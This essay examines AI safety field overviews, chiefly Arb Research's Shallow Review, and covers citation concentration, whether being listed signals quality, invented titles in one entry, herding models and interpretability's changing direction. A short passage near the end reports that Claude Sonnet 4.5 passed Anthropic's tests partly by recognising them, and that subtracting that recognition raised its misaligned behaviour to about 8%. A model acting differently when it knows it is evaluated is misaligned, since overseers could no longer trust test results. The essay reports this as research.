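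The ranking of the most-cited papers also changes less in large fields. Chu and Evans compared each year's top 50 with the next year's. The correlation was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. They think overloaded readers rely on works they already know, and that authors cite those works to show where their own research fits. The pattern held after they controlled for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes.

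Readers also turn to reviews because they have too much to read, so some of the concentration that follows a review may come from the growth of the field rather than the review. AI safety is still small enough that its best-known works should be fairly easy to displace. Arb Research started with about 3,300 candidate links for its review of technical work. But many safety researchers also have to keep up with machine learning, and artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data.

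### From citations to people and money

AI safety agendas should mostly not lose staff and funding the way papers lose citations. An author can cite a review instead of a paper it covers, but a newcomer can't join Arb Research's list instead of an agenda. The closest equivalent is a donor giving to a fund instead of a charity, but the fund passes the money on. The 40% figure is therefore no reason to expect an agenda to shrink after an overview covers it.

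The concentration of citations could carry over to researchers' time, where it might do more harm. An author can add another reference to a paper with almost no effort, but a researcher who spends a year on interpretability can't spend the same year on control. If an overview made a few agendas the standard examples of AI safety, other agendas could lose people they needed, although the shortage of mentors would limit this.

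An overview could also help an agenda while reducing citations to most of its papers. Arb Research listed eighteen outputs on unlearning, and a reader from outside the field might remember one or two. If later papers cited only those, the researchers behind the others would look less influential, even if the overview had brought more money to unlearning as a whole. A grantmaker who compared researchers by citations would then partly be measuring which papers the overview had made famous.

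The kind of overview also matters. Annual Reviews explain how different lines of research fit together, which gives readers a reason to settle on the same central papers. A map with a short entry for each organisation gives them much less reason. Of the AI safety overviews, the survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues is probably the most like an Annual Review, because it organises the literature under a few themes and is easy for other papers to cite. Forum posts and websites are more like Wikipedia. Researchers may learn from them and then cite only the original work, so a lack of citations is poor evidence that nobody uses them. Much of the work these posts and websites cover was itself published as posts, which citation databases may miss.

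The readership also differs. AISafety.com gets an estimated total of about as many monthly visits as nine of the chemistry articles did together, though that could still be a large audience for such a small field. Thompson and Hanley also chose topics that Wikipedia didn't cover at all, whereas a well-known AI safety agenda already appears in several overviews, so another entry may add little that readers couldn't find elsewhere. The trial is more relevant to agendas that no overview has covered, much as star ratings seem to help small charities most.

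The trial also suggests that an overview could change how researchers describe their work before it changes what they do. A researcher who reads about control might start using the word in her introductions while continuing the experiments she had already planned. Counting papers that mention control would then exaggerate the agenda's growth. An early count could also miss real growth, because hiring and grants could take longer to respond than the nine months the trial covered.

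All these studies cover a period when reviews were scarcer. *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?* (2025) examined almost 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that reviews multiplied while their citation advantage over other papers declined. The decline was steepest for systematic reviews and meta-analyses, which follow a fixed procedure to collect and combine results. Narrative reviews, which depend more on the author's interpretation, kept or increased their influence.

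AI-written surveys may change this further. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) argues that they make good surveys harder to find, lead readers to distrust surveys in general, and could bring undeserved citations to some papers. Some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders already ask models to summarise applications. People who can do the same with any research agenda have less need for a list of papers, so overviews may increasingly influence them through the author's opinions about which work is good.

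## Does a place on the list make a weak agenda look sound?

A list that gives every research agenda the same headings can make them all look equally well checked. An entry can describe an agenda accurately even if the agenda has no chance of working, but a reader may assume that somebody has confirmed the facts in the entry, or even that experts have judged the approach worth pursuing.

How strongly a listing indicates quality depends on what it takes to get listed. Suppose a field has 40 sound agendas and 60 weak ones. One list includes nearly every active agenda, and another includes only those that passed a careful check.

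| Kind of list | Sound agendas listed | Weak agendas listed | Share of listed agendas that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every active agenda | 36 | 48 | 43% |
| Agendas that passed a careful check | 32 | 15 | 68% |

An agenda picked at random from the inclusive list is only slightly more likely to be sound than one picked from the whole field. A reader who mistook the list for a selective one would expect 68% of its agendas to be sound, when only 43% are.

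The Shallow Review by Arb Research is an inclusive list. For the first edition, in 2023, the compilers included any agenda they had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. They expected the list to contain more than ten inaccurate claims and asked readers to point them out.

### How Arb Research compiles the review

The third edition covers the year to 30 November 2025. The team collected papers with phrases such as "AI alignment" in their titles or abstracts, everything by about 120 safety researchers, a year of forum posts, and links from other people's lists. A language model filtered the links and assigned them to agendas, but it missed a lot, so the team went through the results by hand. They kept about 800 of some 3,300 links, though *Methodology* also gives lower totals, about 700 out of more than 2,000, which may date from an earlier stage.

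The team spent about two hours on each agenda, up from the one hour or so reported a year earlier in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024). That is still very little for a large agenda. The entry on red-teaming, in which researchers attack AI models to find their weaknesses, lists 57 outputs. Two hours would allow about two minutes for each, which is enough to see what a paper is about but not to check whether its experiments support its conclusions.

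The red-teaming list also includes one paper and one auditing tool twice each, and its outputs include a list of research that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. Comparing agendas by their number of outputs would therefore mislead a reader.

The team asked ten friends in the field to review a draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 technical researchers for a quick review of the parts they knew best. It doesn't report how many replied. Some of the people it thanks also work on the agendas in the review. Filip Sondej, for example, is an author of three of the 18 outputs on unlearning. Specialists like him can spot a missing paper or a bad description, but a researcher who thought unlearning was a dead end probably wouldn't be working on it.

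Besides warning readers about legible work and omissions, Arb Research says that its authors are not specialists in almost any of the work they cover. One such omission came up the year before, when a researcher commented under *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* that he had been on the previous year's list but not the new one. The authors then added a section on his agenda, so his absence evidently had nothing to do with the quality of his work.

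### What an entry contains

A typical entry describes the agenda and explains how the work could make AI safer (its "theory of change"). It lists the year's outputs and some researchers, funders and critiques, and estimates the number of full-time staff. Many entries also indicate whether the agenda is meant to help if alignment turns out to be easy or only if it is very hard.

The arguments for an agenda get more space than the arguments against it. The theory of change is usually a few sentences long, but the critiques are mostly just titles or names. For research on shaping the personalities of AI models, the only critique is a link labelled "Nostalgebraist", a blogger's pseudonym. Readers can learn why the work might succeed without leaving the page, but they have to follow the link to find out what the criticism is.

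The compilers sometimes have to supply the argument for an agenda themselves. In 2023 they set out the assumptions behind the routine adjustment of models' behaviour, but noted that they hadn't seen any of the organisations involved state them. The 2025 entry on this work lists about ten assumptions, including that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. This helps a sceptic see which assumption to reject. But a rationale written by an outsider can make an agenda look better thought out than it is.

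The number of critiques listed for an agenda is a poor guide to its weaknesses. The entry on sparse coding, which tries to separate a neural network's activity into recognisable concepts, lists five critiques. One is by a Google DeepMind team that got disappointing results and gave the method lower priority. The entry on "hyperstition", the idea that stories about AI in the training data shape how models behave, lists none. But the overview estimates that only 1 to 10 people work on hyperstition, compared with 50 to 100 on sparse coding, so critics may have had less to read. The overview also says that it probably missed a lot of criticism. A small, weak agenda can therefore look less controversial than a large one that many people have examined.

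The authors also guess which problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's website, lists 26 agendas for the problem that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, and none for the problem that a plan to prevent catastrophe may be too complex for people to check. The zero is useful evidence of a possible gap, but the 26 is less informative because the count would be the same even if all 26 agendas were going to fail.

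In 2025 the review's graveyard listed only half of FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, and an effort to develop a science of AI evaluations. A separate list names three organisations that were still active but had published no technical safety work that year. An agenda can become inactive because its only researcher changes jobs, and a weak one can stay out of the graveyard for years if people keep publishing on it.

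The review gives each of five AI companies an average safety score, based on three outside raters and ranging from 17% to 51%, but it gives agendas no similar score. The 2023 edition came closest to scoring agendas, as many entries had a line for five criteria from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The criteria included trustworthy leadership, secrecy and commitment to the common good. The compilers declined to score anyone and put a question mark instead, to remind readers how little people in the field know about one another.

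### The invented titles of 2025

AE Studio, the company that surveyed alignment researchers, has an entry in the 2025 edition for its "neglected approaches" agenda. The company looks for good ideas that other researchers have overlooked, especially methods with a "negative alignment tax", which would make AI both safer and more capable.

A commenter who appeared to work on the agenda reported that the entry gave invented titles for all three of its outputs, although the links led to real work. The entry also listed a critique that did not exist, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage". Its web address included the words "example-critique", so it was clearly a placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles and that the reviewers had missed them. The commenter did not know how many other entries had the same problem.

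The invented titles fitted the agenda suspiciously well. One referred to a practical framework for prototyping "negative tax" solutions. The real outputs were a paper on making AI agents more honest, a study of how language models work internally, and a study of what they report about their own subjective experience. Someone who read only the original entry would have thought that the agenda was more coherent than it was and that a critic had taken the trouble to attack it.

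The authors have since corrected the review's website, where the entry for *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* now has the three real titles and no critique. They don't appear to have explained publicly how the mistake happened. When another reader asked how much of the review AI had written, a co-author at Arb Research replied that the team had written all of it and had described its use of language models in the methods section. According to that section, the models did one simple task at a time, such as extracting details about papers, and the team watched the results closely. A model could have invented the titles during one of those tasks even if people wrote all the descriptions, but this is only a guess.

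Anybody who clicked on the critique would have found that it did not exist. The errors in the titles were harder to catch because the links did lead to AE Studio's work. Still, the team missed all of these errors in its own checks, and none of the outside reviewers seems to have noticed them before publication.

A similar mistake remains in the section on synthetic data, which covers the use of AI-generated text to train safer models. There, Arb Research credits a paper on "inoculation prompting" to Said Boulite and colleagues, but elsewhere it credits the same paper to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. Another paper also appears to be listed twice, with a different first author in the synthetic data section. These errors are easy to find only because each paper is listed twice, so there could be others.

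AE Studio's entry describes one company's agenda, so somebody there had a good reason to check it. An estimated 50 to 150 people work on synthetic data at companies and universities, but none is responsible for the whole agenda. Corrections from readers may therefore work best for agendas that belong to a single organisation.

The episode shows that being listed guarantees very little about an agenda. The team knew that people were working on this one and had found links to their work, but it hadn't made sure that the titles were right, so readers can't assume it had checked the research. The episode isn't evidence against AE Studio's research, since a sound agenda could have received the same bad entry.

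### Has anyone used a listing as a credential?

No researcher, funder or critic of an agenda seems to have publicly cited its place in the Shallow Review as a sign that it is sound. AE Studio used the review's list for its survey but asked researchers to rate the agendas, which it wouldn't have needed to do if it thought being listed settled their quality. Open Philanthropy classes its grant for an update to the review as capacity building, and its grant page, *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research*, doesn't mention using the review to judge agendas.

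Researchers care whether they appear on the list. Besides the researcher who had dropped off it in 2024, a reader of the 2025 edition suggested another post for one of the agendas. But people can want a listing so that others will find their work, without expecting it to prove the work is sound.

The closest example of borrowed credibility involves the review itself, rather than an agenda listed in it. Longterm Wiki's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the review a credibility rating of 3 out of 5, or "good". The entry bases this rating on where the review was published, the forum LessWrong, and describes such sources as having community review or editorial standards. Every post on the forum could get the same rating, whether or not anyone had checked it. If a reader trusted an agenda because it appeared in a review rated "good", they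 would be relying only on the forum's reputation.

The lack of public examples is only weak evidence against the worry. A newcomer who wrongly assumes that experts have approved an agenda has no reason to say so publicly, and applicants might mention a listing in grant proposals that outsiders never see. It would be stronger evidence if grantmakers said that applicants never did this, but none appears to have commented.

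### The case for listing almost everything

Reviewers often misjudge new ideas, so a strict filter would exclude some good ones. In 2022, externalized reasoning oversight was little more than the summer project that Larsen and Lifland described. A reviewer could reasonably have left it out, but the list would then have missed the start of a major line of research. By 2025, Arb Research estimated that 10 to 100 people worked on monitoring models' chains of thought, a closely related approach, with funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This growth doesn't prove that the approach is sound.

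Short investigations are particularly likely to get such judgements wrong. One organisation that looked for promising ways to help animals spent one to five hours on some of its reports. It later said it had been a mistake not to recommend work against the use of bait fish, which had looked less promising in its shallow research. The Shallow Review spent two hours on each agenda, which is within the same range. If it had used that time to decide which agendas to include, it would probably have made similar mistakes, and readers would never have seen the agendas it rejected.

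Inclusion also makes criticism easier, though it doesn't ensure that a weak agenda is criticised well. A critic needs to know what an agenda's supporters are trying to do and which papers represent it, and an entry gives both in one place. One reader of the 2025 edition argued in the comments that research on AI control probably makes a catastrophe more likely, because it reduces the chance of early warnings. The remark was a single sentence, and most agendas received no such challenge.

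Supporters of broad lists can also say that readers know how to discount them, which is plausible for a grantmaker who used to be a researcher and can tell a strong paper from a weak one. A newcomer is far less able to do this, and helping newcomers is one of the review's purposes. Newcomers may also miss the warnings at the start of the post, because the agendas also appear in a linked spreadsheet and on a website where each has its own page. Someone who follows a link straight to the page on neglected approaches finds the theory of change and the papers without being told that non-specialists wrote the review.

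The organisation that studied ways to help animals opened its reports with a warning about how little time it had spent on them. It thought this was enough, but later wished it had stressed the point more strongly and in more places.

### The case for verdicts

A verdict helps most when readers can't judge the research themselves. If 200 newcomers each take three hours to find out that an agenda rests on a mistake, they spend 600 hours learning what one expert could have told them. Larks made much the same complaint about poor papers.

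Assessing an agenda well takes much longer than writing an entry in the Shallow Review, though. One researcher who had written about three critical assessments of other people's alignment agendas said that each had taken something like 100 hours, just to explain clearly why he disagreed. At that rate, assessing 70 agendas would take 7,000 hours, or about three and a half years full-time. Describing them briefly, at two hours each, would take 140 hours.

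A wrong verdict can also do more damage than a wrong description. The Effective Altruism Forum's moderators offer to help critics get comments from an organisation before publishing, because many more people see a critique than see its correction. Even a fair verdict can offend people the author may later need as colleagues or funders. Larks and Zvi held back some of their negative verdicts. Authors who know an agenda best are also the most likely to have friends or rivals working on it.

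An overview also reflects its author's taste. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, warns that it is probably biased towards the areas its author knew best, even though it mainly sorts topics and doesn't rank them. Adding verdicts would give such preferences more influence. Unlike an inclusive list, Gasteiger's newsletter *Paper Highlights of October 2026* (2026) selects what its author considers the best recent safety research on leading models, a choice he calls "obviously, subjective". Readers know that a place in it reflects one person's approval, and can decide how much they trust him.

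Arb Research also used Gasteiger's links as a source for its own review. If a paper appears in both, a reader may think that Arb and Gasteiger independently judged it important, when Arb may have found it through Gasteiger's links. An inclusive list can therefore reflect other people's judgments without showing whose they were.

The list can also contain its authors' opinions. The 2025 edition describes research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in general, as having led to a stream of "exciting work". The authors put most of their opinions in a separate editorial of about 6,000 words, so people who use only the list will miss them. These readers may still assume that an occasional compliment in an entry is based on a comparison between agendas, but nobody made one.

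Experts may also reach opposite verdicts on an agenda because they disagree about how hard AI safety will be. Adjusting a model's behaviour through training looks promising to someone who thinks a model would struggle to hide bad intentions, and nearly useless to someone who expects it to hide them easily. An average of their scores would not show why they disagree. A reader of the 2023 edition suggested a survey written from a single, openly stated point of view that explains which assumptions each agenda depends on. He thought this would be much harder than collecting descriptions and that such an opinionated survey would never become the standard one, but that it would help researchers find out what they disagreed about.

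## Do overviews cause herding, or counter it?

Readers who can't judge an agenda themselves may, when experts disagree about it, look at how many people have chosen to work on it. This is often sensible, because those people may know something the reader doesn't. But if everyone reasons this way, a field can settle on the wrong agenda even though most of its members had evidence for a better one. An overview could make this more likely by showing which agendas are popular, or less likely by explaining the evidence or pointing out neglected work.

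### How a sensible crowd goes wrong

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagined 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Before anyone arrives, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also gets an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer the first one's tip. It cancels out her own, so she relies on the 51% and picks A. She would have picked A whichever tip she had, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was and also picks A, as does everyone after him.

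The second person acted reasonably, but her choice hurt everyone who chose after her. If she had followed her own tip, the third person would have learned about it and gone to B. Banerjee called this harm a "herd externality". Another of his examples of herding was academics who work on a topic because it is "hot".

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models information cascades, which begin when a person who has seen earlier choices does best to copy them, whatever her own evidence suggests. The paper calculates how often the resulting herd is wrong.

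To apply their simplest version to AI safety, suppose newcomers choose one after another between agendas A and B. A is better, but at first the two seem equally likely to be. Each newcomer studies the question and reaches a private view that is right 70% of the time. She can also see what earlier newcomers chose, but not why, and she tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. The first newcomer follows her own view. The second chooses the same agenda as her if his own view favors it, and tosses a coin if it doesn't.

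| Private views of the first two | Chance | Both choose A | They split | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| First right, second wrong | 21% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0% |
| First wrong, second right | 21% | 0% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Total | 100% | 59.5% | 21% | 19.5% |

If the first two newcomers both choose A, the third should choose A even if she favours B. The first must have favoured A, and the second either favoured it too or tossed a coin, so together their choices outweigh her one contrary view. The fourth knows that the third would have chosen A whatever her own view, so he learns nothing from her choice and copies as well. If the first two split, their choices cancel out and the third follows her own view, as the first did.

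If *p* is the chance that a private view is right, the herd eventually settles on the better agenda with this probability:

*p*(1 + *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

For *p* = 0.7, this is 1.19 / 1.58, or about 75%. The herd is wrong about 25% of the time, which is hardly better than the 30% for one person working alone. If 21 newcomers instead pooled their private views and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 3% of the time, and a hundred newcomers would be wrong less than once in 10,000 tries.

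Herds also form quickly. In this example, there is a 79% chance that one has started after two choices. After ten choices, the chance is above 99.9%, even if private views are barely better than guesses.

A better-informed leader can make the herd less accurate. Suppose the first newcomer, the leader, is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%. If the second newcomer disagrees with her, he no longer tosses a coin but copies her, because her view is slightly more reliable than his own. All the others copy her too, so the herd is right only 71% of the time. It would be right 75% of the time if she were no better informed than the rest. In AI safety, the leader might be a famous researcher or a large funder.

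Even a large herd is based on what one or two people knew, so a little new evidence can break it up. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much public evidence helps when private views are right 75% of the time. With no public evidence, the herd was right 81% of the time by the thousandth person. With an average of one piece of public evidence per thousand people, each piece no more reliable than a single private view, this rose to 86%, and with an average of ten, to 98%.

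Once a herd has formed, more public evidence makes everyone better off. But weak evidence that arrives before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because the first few to choose may rely on it, and their choices then stop revealing what they know themselves. An early overview of a new agenda could have this effect if its author had little evidence.

### Choices and reasons

Bikhchandani and colleagues noted that a cascade can start even if people know only how many more of those before them chose one option than the other. An overview that estimates how many people work on each agenda gives readers roughly this information. Readers get some of the evidence behind those choices when an overview explains the reasons for an agenda and the results so far.

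For example, a newcomer who reads that 10 to 50 people work on machine unlearning might take this as a modest sign that it works. In July 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that current methods mostly suppress a model's knowledge without removing it. Someone with full control of the model can undo the suppression fairly easily. A newcomer who knows this can ask whether a better method would avoid the problem, or whether suppression is good enough for models that stay on a company's servers.

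Arb Research's review records people's choices in its staff estimates and lists of funders, and it links to evidence. Reading a staff estimate takes a second, but judging a critique might take an afternoon, so readers in a hurry may learn mostly what others chose.

Conversations can have the same effect. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, by someone who has mentored newcomers at MATS, SPAR and elsewhere, describes people going round workshops asking established experts what to work on. The mentor never found a good way to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus". The post recommends that people distinguish what they have observed themselves from what they have heard, and name the source of second-hand opinions. A listener who hears the same opinion from three people can then tell whether it came from one expert.

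Sharing evidence creates a different risk. The hundred newcomers who pooled their views did so well because their mistakes were independent. If they had all learned about an agenda from the same summary, and its author had misread the main result, they would have made the same mistake, and pooling their views would not have corrected it.

### Where the model fits badly

In the model, one agenda is better for every newcomer, but a mathematician and a software engineer with the same evidence could rightly choose different agendas.

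The model also ignores crowding. The hundredth researcher on an agenda will usually find that others have taken the best projects, whereas a good restaurant may be just as good for its hundredth customer. Banerjee considered a version in which the first person to find the right answer gets a larger reward than those who follow, which he thought plausibly described academia. In that version, people trust their own evidence for longer, but a large enough crowd can still persuade them to join it.

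Donors can reveal more through their choices than newcomers can. A gift of $50,000 suggests more confidence than one of $500, and Banerjee thought herding was less likely when people could vary their choices in this way. A newcomer usually has to choose a single position, which shows others which agenda she preferred but not how strongly.

People in AI safety also talk to one another and publish results all the time. Both should help break up herds, so real herds are probably weaker and shorter-lived than those in the model.

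### The music-market experiment

It is hard to tell whether something is popular because it is good or because it was popular earlier, since history happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by running the same market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers and young adults, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to as many songs as they liked, and they rated each one before choosing whether to download it.

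A randomly chosen fifth of participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top.

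In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in every one of the eight worlds than among people who chose independently. Success was also harder to predict. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Cornell Alumni Magazine quoted Watts describing a song that came first in one world and fortieth in another.

A song's quality, which Salganik and colleagues measured by its popularity in the independent group, still affected its success. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) found similar results with 2,930 new participants, who were generally older.

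Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second run, which suggests that ordering songs by popularity strengthened the effect. But this comparison is less reliable than the others, because people were not randomly assigned to the two runs. The researchers recruited for each run from different parts of the website, and 74% of participants in the second run were female, compared with 36% in the first. They doubted that this made much difference.

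The median participant listened to only one song, so the download counts could have a large effect just by influencing which songs people tried. Someone with an hour to spend on a review of about seventy agendas also has to choose what to read, and might reasonably start with the biggest. A list of agendas ordered by size would most resemble the second run. Arb Research groups agendas by method and gives wide ranges for their staff numbers, which probably makes it harder to see which agendas are most popular.

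However, a newcomer may spend years on an agenda, and so has much more reason to look into it first than a listener choosing a song that lasts a few minutes. Other researchers can also leave a newcomer with less to do, whereas other people's downloads don't make a song less enjoyable. The experiment shows that seeing other people's choices can make popular options even more popular, but the size of the effect could be very different in AI safety.

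### Easy problems and the streetlight

A field can also become concentrated without anyone copying anyone else. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, and neglects the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compared the field to the drunk in the joke who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there.

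His main explanation is selection. Two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises she is getting nowhere and switches to technical governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small results. He feels he is making progress and his funders can see what he has done, so he stays.

Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one. If 60% of those on the hard problem and 20% of those on the easy one leave each year, 8 people remain on the hard problem after two years and 32 on the easy one. The easy problem's share has grown from half to four-fifths without anyone looking at what others were doing.

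Wentworth also thinks newcomers flinch away from hard problems. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so she can't rely on their readings. She sees no way to begin, so she returns to easier work and only afterwards finds a justification. Her friends help her do this by acting as if her work is useful. Wentworth mainly blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, because he thinks progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He would recruit people at that level and have them form a mostly separate community.

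That proposal resembles Banerjee's result that a large group can do better if its first members choose without seeing one another's decisions, because their choices then reveal what each of them knew. Larks tried something similar when he wrote his donation choices in a cipher.

Wentworth assumed that most researchers are working on the wrong things and linked to arguments for this elsewhere. He also acknowledged that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on. His argument may therefore explain why the field is concentrated without showing that this is a mistake.

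Many researchers would reply that solving an easier version of a problem is a useful step towards solving the full one, or that it will help make the next generation of AI systems safe enough to work on the rest. Wentworth expected both replies and treated them as rationalisations. But either reply could still be correct, even if some researchers adopted it because it was convenient.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda's team, makes a stronger case for working where progress is visible. The team believes research moves faster when experiments regularly show whether it is working, even if powerful AI is 20 years away, and compares basic research without clear milestones to fumbling in the dark. It chooses a test that can be run on today's models and should track progress towards a larger goal. The team accepts that future models will differ in many ways,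 so a method could pass the test and still fail later.

The two sides therefore disagree about how much people can learn from current models about dangerous ones. If the hardest problems appear only in much more capable systems, years of successful experiments could fail to address them. But if milder versions exist today, researchers who refuse to study them give up the best available evidence. Some problems may also be neglected simply because the field has so few technical staff that nobody has got round to them yet.

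Overviews could strengthen the drift that Wentworth described, because they tend to favour legible work. Bob's results would appear in a list of the year's papers, but Alice's discovery that she had no way forward probably wouldn't. A newcomer might then see an active agenda and an empty one, and not know that capable people had tried the empty one and given up. The drift would still happen without overviews, though, since funders and employers can see Bob's results for themselves.

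### What experts say about independent thought

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most enthusiastic about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations and governance. Their more common complaints about the field included too little independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical arguments. The second is nearly the opposite of Wentworth's complaint.

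The interviewer asked people to answer from their own understanding and not defer to others. The interviewees disagreed with standard views more than he had expected, and he concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might think. This pattern could come from a cascade, in which people act alike while privately holding different views, or from an ordinary field whose members disagree and say so when asked. The sample was small, and he chose it partly for diversity of opinion. It included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which several interviewees criticised.

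### Why interpretability became popular

In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other safety research. It had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in about five years. He thought it attracted more than its share of newcomers partly because its puzzles are appealing, and partly because it had better educational resources and was easier to enter than newer areas. His examples of more neglected work included AI control and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. He also worried that too few people seemed excited about scalable oversight and robustness.

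He still wanted more people in every area of AI safety, including interpretability, and thought many people worried too much about neglectedness. He expected to be much less effective in another area, because he enjoys interpretability's problems and likes getting quick results. But he advised people with no strong preference to choose something more neglected.

Nanda's explanation comes closest to linking written material with the popularity of an agenda. He is unusually well placed to judge, since he has taught many newcomers and helped produce some of the resources. But tutorials and lists of open problems make it easier to start on one agenda, whereas field overviews show the reader several. Nanda was also giving his impression, and nobody has tested how many people would have chosen interpretability without the tutorials.

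This kind of popularity need not be herding either. If 50 people each find the same puzzle fascinating and the same tutorial helpful, they can all end up working on interpretability without knowing about one another. A list that showed them how crowded the field was might lead some of them to choose another one.

### How results changed the direction of interpretability

Nanda's team has since changed its own research. It used to try to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding. Researchers hoped that the concepts these autoencoders found would give them a readable description of whatever a model was computing.

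Google DeepMind's researchers first measured how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's original activity from a limited number of concepts. The scores improved, but nobody knew how high they had to be for the tool to be useful. The researchers learned much more by trying it on particular tasks. They had predicted that a detector built from these concepts would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Results on unlearning were also poor. The tool was still good at revealing things researchers hadn't thought to look for, such as signs that a model was planning ahead.

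An example from Anthropic supported the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but this was because it had become much better at recognising them. By comparing a single pair of prompts, researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite all the work that had gone into them.

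The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority because it thought the field was investing more in them than their usefulness justified. It still regards complete reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, but it has asked other researchers to join it in a more practical approach.

In this case, the DeepMind team redirected its work because of experimental results and the judgement of senior researchers. Arb Research's list of critiques of sparse coding includes the team's disappointing results, so the overview recorded the change of mind after the experiments had caused it. Open Philanthropy had also asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders in its early-2025 call, which may have encouraged other researchers to move, but the DeepMind team attributes its own decision to what it learned from its experiments.

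The announcement could cause new herding. Nanda's team is well known, so newcomers might take up practical interpretability only because DeepMind has, just as people copy the leader in the model. But the team published its results and reasoning, so others can check whether they apply elsewhere. Someone who believes that complete reverse-engineering needs another ten years can read the same evidence and keep working on it.

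### Small agendas and gaps

A headcount can also lead readers to choose less crowded agendas. Suppose two agendas seem equally promising, but 100 people work on one and 5 on the other. If each doubling of an agenda's staff adds the same amount of progress, one more person adds about 18 times as much to the smaller agenda as to the larger. Readers would join the smaller agenda if they thought about crowding, but the larger one if they took its headcount as a sign of quality.

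If the larger agenda grew through a cascade, its size is weak evidence of its quality. In the worked example, the odds that a herd chose the better agenda are about three to one, whether it has three people or 100. The other 97 people make the agenda more crowded without adding evidence that it is better.

If progress follows the same doubling rule, people are best divided in proportion to how promising the agendas are, rather than evenly, so an agenda that is ten times as promising as another should have ten times as many people. Arb Research estimates that 50 to 100 people work on sparse coding and 1 to 10 on hyperstition, so sparse coding could be anywhere from 5 to 100 times as large. Even a reader who knew exactly how promising each agenda was could not tell from these figures which one needed more people.

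Some work also gets easier as more people join. Training a sparse autoencoder on a large model is expensive, but once somebody has done it, others can use it cheaply for many projects. An agenda that depends on shared tools may achieve very little with three people but a lot with thirty. Banerjee found that people herd more when a choice becomes more valuable as others make it. They may then be right to converge on one option, although it could still be the wrong one.

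Overviews can reveal problems that nobody is working on, as the *Orthodox Problems* page did when it listed no agendas for plans too complex for people to check. A researcher who knows only her own area would struggle to find such a gap, because she would have to rule out work everywhere else. But the gap may exist either because nobody has thought of the problem or because several people tried it and left, as Alice did. A newcomer has found an opportunity in the first case, but in the second she should talk to someone who gave up before she starts.

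Too many readers could also respond to the same gap. If 30 people learn that an agenda has only five researchers and all of them join, some would have been more useful where they were. In practice, a shortage of mentors would stop most of them from joining. A small agenda is more likely to gain one or two people, which could still matter a great deal to a group of five.

### Can anyone blame the overviews?

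Nobody has shown that an overview caused AI safety researchers to crowd into one agenda. The popularity of interpretability is the best-documented case of possible overcrowding, and it has other likely causes: enthusiasm among senior researchers, good tutorials, and the many mentors who taught it in programmes such as MATS. Interpretability also grew despite the scepticism in Larsen and Lifland's overview.

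Overviews might still have helped make interpretability popular by giving it its own heading and a long list of papers, which made it look like an established field. Citations similarly concentrate on a few papers after a prestigious review.

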